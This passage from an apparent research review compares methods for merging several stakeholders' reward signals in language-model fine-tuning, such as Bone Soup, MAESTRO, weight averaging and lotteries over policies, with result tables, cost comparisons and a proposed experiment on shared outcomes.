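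The weights in the average have to account for the mixtures. For a user who wants 55 percent of the weight on r₁, the first component gets a weight of 0.75 and the second gets 0.25, since 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. For a user who cares only about r₁, the weights are 3 and −2. When Xie and colleagues skipped this conversion and used the user's weights directly, Bone Soup lost much of its advantage and fell behind Rewarded Soups on one of three trade-offs.

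They tested Bone Soup on question answering, with a model called T5-large, and on assistant answers and Reddit summaries, with Llama 2 7B. They measured hypervolume, which for two rewards is the area covering every combination of rewards that some model in a method's range matches or beats. Higher is better:

| Trade-off | Rewarded Soups | Multi-objective decoding | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless answers | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
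| Helpful and humorous answers | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithful and well-liked summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Factual and relevant answers | 0.28 | – | 0.35 |
| Complete and relevant answers | 0.82 | – | 0.86 |
| Factual and complete answers | 0.17 | – | 0.20 |

Bone Soup beat Rewarded Soups on every trade-off, by 5 to 84 percent. Multi-objective decoding did only about as well as Rewarded Soups, although it takes more computation to run. Xie and colleagues also report that, in question answering, Bone Soup came close to models trained separately on each merged reward and sometimes surpassed them. That comparison is less convincing because the separately trained models supplied only two or three points in each range of trade-offs, while Bone Soup supplied nine to eleven.

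Training components on mixtures also worked in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), which used supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Merging models that each specialized in one objective often caused sharp trade-offs, while merging models each trained on a mixture that leaned toward one objective gave the best average performance with both Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-7B.

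Models also seem to merge better after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. In *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), averaging parameters reduced performance by an average of 22 percent for models trained with supervised fine-tuning and 17 percent for models trained with reinforcement learning. With TIES, a merging method that first discards small parameter changes, the losses were 19 and 7 percent. But these experiments merged models skilled at different tasks, so, like the mergers of mathematics and coding specialists, they are weak evidence about stakeholders whose values conflict.

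### Combining predictions

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (*PoEM*, 2026) directly tested whether multiplying policies adds their rewards, the identity behind multi-objective decoding. They trained a separate model on each reward, combined the models' log-probabilities word by word, and compared the result with a model trained on the combined reward. Most of the models had only 0.6 billion parameters.

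For 11 combinations of learned reward models, the combined predictions achieved 78 to 108 percent of the reward improvement from training on the combined reward. In all 11 cases, they also came closer to the trained model's behavior than the starting model did. In a mathematics test that rewarded correct answers and short ones, the combined models came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average answer length. The better of the two separate models missed by as much as 10 percentage points or 88 tokens.

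The match was worse for rewards that measured simple properties of the text, such as formality or average sentence length. When Hamidieh and colleagues combined 2 to 16 of these rewards, the merged predictions didn't move far enough from the starting model, because the training algorithms discard the scale of the reward. An average of several unrelated rewards varies less than any one of them, but one of the algorithms rescales it, so training on the average changes the model as much as training on a single reward would. If developers instead average the separate models' changes, those changes partly cancel. For k unrelated rewards with equal weights, multiplying the average change by √k corrects this. With a correction of this kind, the merged predictions achieved 83 to 100 percent of the improvement.

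Repeated training runs also differ, so some mismatch is unavoidable. Hamidieh and colleagues trained a second model on each of nine combined rewards, using a different random seed. These second models had the same median error as the combined predictions, although they came closer in six of the nine cases. The weakest results came from models that had learned from a fixed set of comparisons instead of their own new answers. Combining those models achieved most of the reward but not the behavior. The combined model matched the model trained on the combined reward more closely than the starting model did in only 13 of 32 cases.

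Mixing word by word can lose a compromise entirely, as in the example where A and B start with the same word. To test whether this happens in practice, Hamidieh and colleagues reweighted responses from the word-by-word mixture to estimate what mixing whole responses would give. They did this for three combined rewards at two strengths each. The two kinds of mixture earned nearly the same reward, and the whole-response mixture was further from the trained model in all six cases.

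This result is reassuring for the properties tested, such as formality and vocabulary, which a model can adjust gradually as it writes. It doesn't show what happens when two people want opposite conclusions, because the model's first sentence may then commit the rest of the answer to one side.

### One model for every weighting

Gupta and colleagues proposed merging rewards in a single model whose prompt states the weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained such a model from Llama 2 7B in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, using prompts such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Their method, MAESTRO, varies the weights during training and focuses on those that currently give the model the lowest weighted reward.

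In one of their examples, a user asks which animals a person can hunt for fun. The model lists animals when all the weight is on helpfulness and refuses to answer when all the weight is on harmlessness. With equal weights, it lists animals but tells the user to check local laws and get the right licenses. Like C, this answer is a compromise that neither extreme produces.

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with several other methods over five random seeds. For each weighting, they calculated the weighted reward of the model's answers, then averaged over the weightings. Higher is better:

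| Method | When it merges | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Before training | 1.32 | 1.51 | 0.60 |
| Panacea | Before training | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Bone Soup | Before and after | 1.12 | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| Rewarded Soups | After training | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

MAESTRO's lead on the two assistant tasks is many times larger than the variation between seeds. Its lowest weighted reward across the weightings was also higher than any other method's. For harmlessness and helpfulness, that minimum was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soup and 0.29 for Rewarded Soups. The results are less clear for summarization, where Panacea and Bone Soup had higher averages than MAESTRO. The two reward models' scores for summaries were almost independent, which left little trade-off to learn.

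Combining the rewards before training was not enough to do well, though. Panacea also trains a single model on weighted rewards, but it draws the weights from a fixed distribution and puts them into the model's parameters instead of the prompt. It did worse than both merging methods on the assistant tasks. Lee and colleagues had to write their own version of Panacea, so its developers might have gotten better results. In a separate test of MAESTRO with fixed distributions, the distribution that worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness worked worst for humor and helpfulness. The quality of a single model thus depends heavily on the weightings used to train it.

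The comparison also independently tests Bone Soup. The original version moves the merged model further from the starting model, by an amount the developers choose using validation data. Lee and colleagues left out this step because the validation data in the released code overlap with the training data. Even without it, Bone Soup's hypervolume was 8, 26 and 59 percent higher than that of Rewarded Soups on the three tasks.

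The most direct test of whether to aggregate values before or after optimization would compare these methods with a separate model trained for each weighting. Lee and colleagues trained such models, plotted their results, and report that MAESTRO matched or exceeded them. But the comparison over five seeds doesn't include the separate models.

### What each approach costs

For n stakeholders, the costs of each approach are roughly as follows:

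| Approach | Initial training runs | If the weights change | If a stakeholder joins | Models stored | Models run per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the merged reward | 1 per weighting | 1 new run | 1 new run per weighting | 1 per weighting | 1 |
| One model with weights in the prompt | 1 | Edit the prompt | 1 new run | 1 | 1 |
| Weight averaging | n | Average again | 1 new run | n | 1 |
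| Bone Soup | n, plus trial runs | Average again | n + 1 new runs | n | 1 |
| Multi-objective decoding | n | Change the mixing weights | 1 new run | n | n |
| Lottery over policies | n | Change the odds | 1 new run | n | 1 |

Lee and colleagues measured training times for two objectives. Training a separate model for each of eleven weightings took 102 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or about 9 hours per model. Rewarded Soups took 18.5 hours, Bone Soup at least 18.8, and MAESTRO 9 hours.

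These figures suggest that merging models after optimization takes less training than producing a separate model for every weighting. But a system that gives everyone the same answer needs only one weighting, once its designers have agreed on it. Training on the merged reward then takes one run, while merging fine-tuned models takes one run per stakeholder. A thousand runs for a thousand stakeholders would be hard to justify, although developers could reduce the number by grouping people with similar values.

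The ranking of methods by training compute changes again when stakeholders often join or leave. With weight averaging or a lottery, developers can add a stakeholder by training one more model, or remove one by dropping that stakeholder's model. Bone Soup loses this advantage because each of its component models trains on a mixture of everyone's rewards, so a newcomer changes every mixture. It also needs trial runs to choose the mixtures. Xie and colleagues tried three options for 20 percent of the usual training steps each, which adds up to 60 percent to the training compute.

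A new stakeholder may not need a new model if existing models already cover similar values. Hamidieh and colleagues approximated a new reward by finding the combination of existing models that best predicted its scores on sample responses. About 100 prompts with four responses each gave nearly the same weights as the full set of 323 prompts. They also calculated in advance how well the existing models could account for the new reward. Across three sets of models, the approximation recovered a median of 55 to 69 percent of the improvement for rewards that the existing models accounted for better, and 22 to 43 percent for the rest. If a designer used this method for people, it would therefore work worst for new stakeholders whose values differed most from those of existing stakeholders.

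A single model with weights in its prompt can also generalize somewhat to new objectives. Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO on one pair of objectives, then changed only the prompt to describe another pair. The model covered most of the new range of trade-offs, but both pairs included helpfulness, so only one objective was new.

Multi-objective decoding adds to running costs, which matter more than training costs for a widely used system. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest avoiding the extra cost by training a single model to imitate the combination, but the developers would then have to retrain it whenever they changed the weights.

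### Whether merging later limits damage from flawed rewards

Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging separately trained models could reduce the harm from badly designed rewards and failed training runs. In image captioning, they trained models on two automatic measures of quality and evaluated them on other measures. Averaged models often did better on these other measures than either separate model. This is evidence that using two flawed rewards is better than using one, but training on the merged reward also uses both.

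The running example suggests when merging later would help. Suppose there is a fourth answer, F, which is worthless to both stakeholders, but Stakeholder 1's reward model mistakenly scores it at 1.3. Stakeholder 2's model correctly scores it at 0. With equal weights, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, the policies would give F these probabilities:

| Mistaken score for F | Trained on merged reward | Geometric mixture of whole answers | Lottery over policies |
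|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 32% | 32% | 48% |
| 3 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 50% |

When the error is moderate, averaging the rewards puts F at 0.65, just below C, while Stakeholder 1's separate policy produces F 95 percent of the time. The lottery therefore does worse than training on the merged reward. When the error is large, the averaged reward strongly favors F, but the lottery limits F to the half of cases in which the system draws Stakeholder 1's policy. The geometric mixture equals the policy for the merged reward, errors included, so it offers no protection. Merging later therefore contains the damage from a large error in one reward model when the system uses a lottery, but not in general.

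No formula for weight averaging settles the question, so it has to be tested by experiment. Experiments by Xie and colleagues favor averaging at least some rewards before training. A model trained only for factuality moved away from the starting model faster, and reached the stopping limit sooner, than component models trained on a mixture of rewards. The component models trained on a mixture were also more stable and even earned more factuality reward. Xie and colleagues think the reward models partly corrected each other's errors. However, the score came from the same kind of reward model that guided the training, so a higher score doesn't guarantee more factual answers.

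As a stricter check, Lee and colleagues scored answers with reward models they hadn't used in training. MAESTRO still outscored the other methods on harmlessness and helpfulness, so its advantage didn't come only from exploiting particular reward models, although the new reward models may share some flaws with the old ones. Rewards-in-Context, another single-model method, collapsed on this check. It learns from example answers labeled with their reward scores, and users then ask for the scores they want. Both methods produce one model that responds to stated preferences, so the difference in results must come from how they train it.

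Combining existing models could also hide a flaw in a new reward. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that a rare response that the reward mistakenly scores very high might not appear among the sample responses they use to fit the weights. A model trained on the reward could then find and exploit that response, even though combining existing models had not revealed the flaw. They did not test whether their method predicts such failures.

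### Attributes in place of people

The experiments mostly test conflicts between attributes of an answer. Their helpfulness reward, for example, comes from a model trained on many people's comparisons. Developers pooled those comparisons, so the reward doesn't reflect any disagreement among those people about what counts as helpful. Training separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness therefore doesn't keep different people's values separate.

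Attributes are also often easier to reconcile than people. The same user may want an answer that is both helpful and harmless, and the hunting answer with legal advice does fairly well on both. Some of the rewards hardly conflict. In one of Rame and colleagues' assistant experiments, all four reward models assessed whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in their design and training. By contrast, one stakeholder may want A and another B, and both may find every compromise poor. Success at combining helpfulness with humor is weak evidence that merging would work for them.

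The weights also mean different things. A user who asks for 30 percent humor is describing their own taste, while designers who give a stakeholder 30 percent of the weight in a public system are deciding how much that person's interests count. Hypervolume measures how well a method covers the whole range of trade-offs, which is useful when users choose their own weights. A shared system operates at only one point in that range, and the method with the largest hypervolume may not be the best one there.

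No people judged whether the merged systems served them better. Xie and colleagues used reward models and GPT-4, and they list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. Lee and colleagues used reward models throughout. A system's scores can improve on every objective without benefiting the people affected by its answers.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging is the wrong goal because people's preferences form clusters, and the average may fall between them and match no real group. This is a strong argument for personalization when each user gets a private answer. It is weaker for shared outcomes, because how much people value the result matters more than whether the average represents a real person, and a good compromise like C may be nobody's favorite.

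### A fairer test

A better experiment would start with people who disagree about prompts that need a single shared answer, such as a rule for a shared workspace. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) provides part of the design. It fits a reward model to each user's feedback, treats that model as distinct from the user's actual satisfaction, and aims to raise average satisfaction across the population. But it gives each user a personal policy, so a test of shared outcomes would need one system for everyone instead.

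Researchers would need to measure how much each person values compromises. They could do this by asking people to choose between lotteries, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, although they would still have to decide how to compare the results across people. They should train reward models on only some of the responses and keep the rest for evaluation.

Researchers should compare at least training on the merged reward, weight averaging, word-by-word decoding and a lottery over policies. Each method should start from the same model and use the same feedback. Researchers should report results both for equal amounts of training and for equal distance from the starting model, since a method can score higher just by optimizing harder. They should also repeat each training run, as Hamidieh and colleagues did for some rewards, to see how much of the difference between methods is due to chance.

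Participants should then judge the answers without knowing which method produced them. The researchers should report average satisfaction, the results for the worst-off people, and whether people prefer a method's policy to the lottery. They would need to ask people about the lottery both before and after the draw, because someone may accept an even chance and still object to losing.

The prompts should include some with good compromises and some with poor ones. With strong optimization, training on the merged reward should beat the lottery where compromises are good and only match its average where they are poor. If the advantage appeared only where compromises were good, that would support the explanation that separate optimization discards information about compromises. If it were equally large where they were poor, that would suggest that one method trained better models.

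Researchers could test robustness in the same experiment by adding a known error to one person's reward model and increasing its size. They could also pay some participants according to how well the final system serves them and tell them how the system combines reports. This would show whether merging rewards still helps when people have a reason to exaggerate and know how to do it well.
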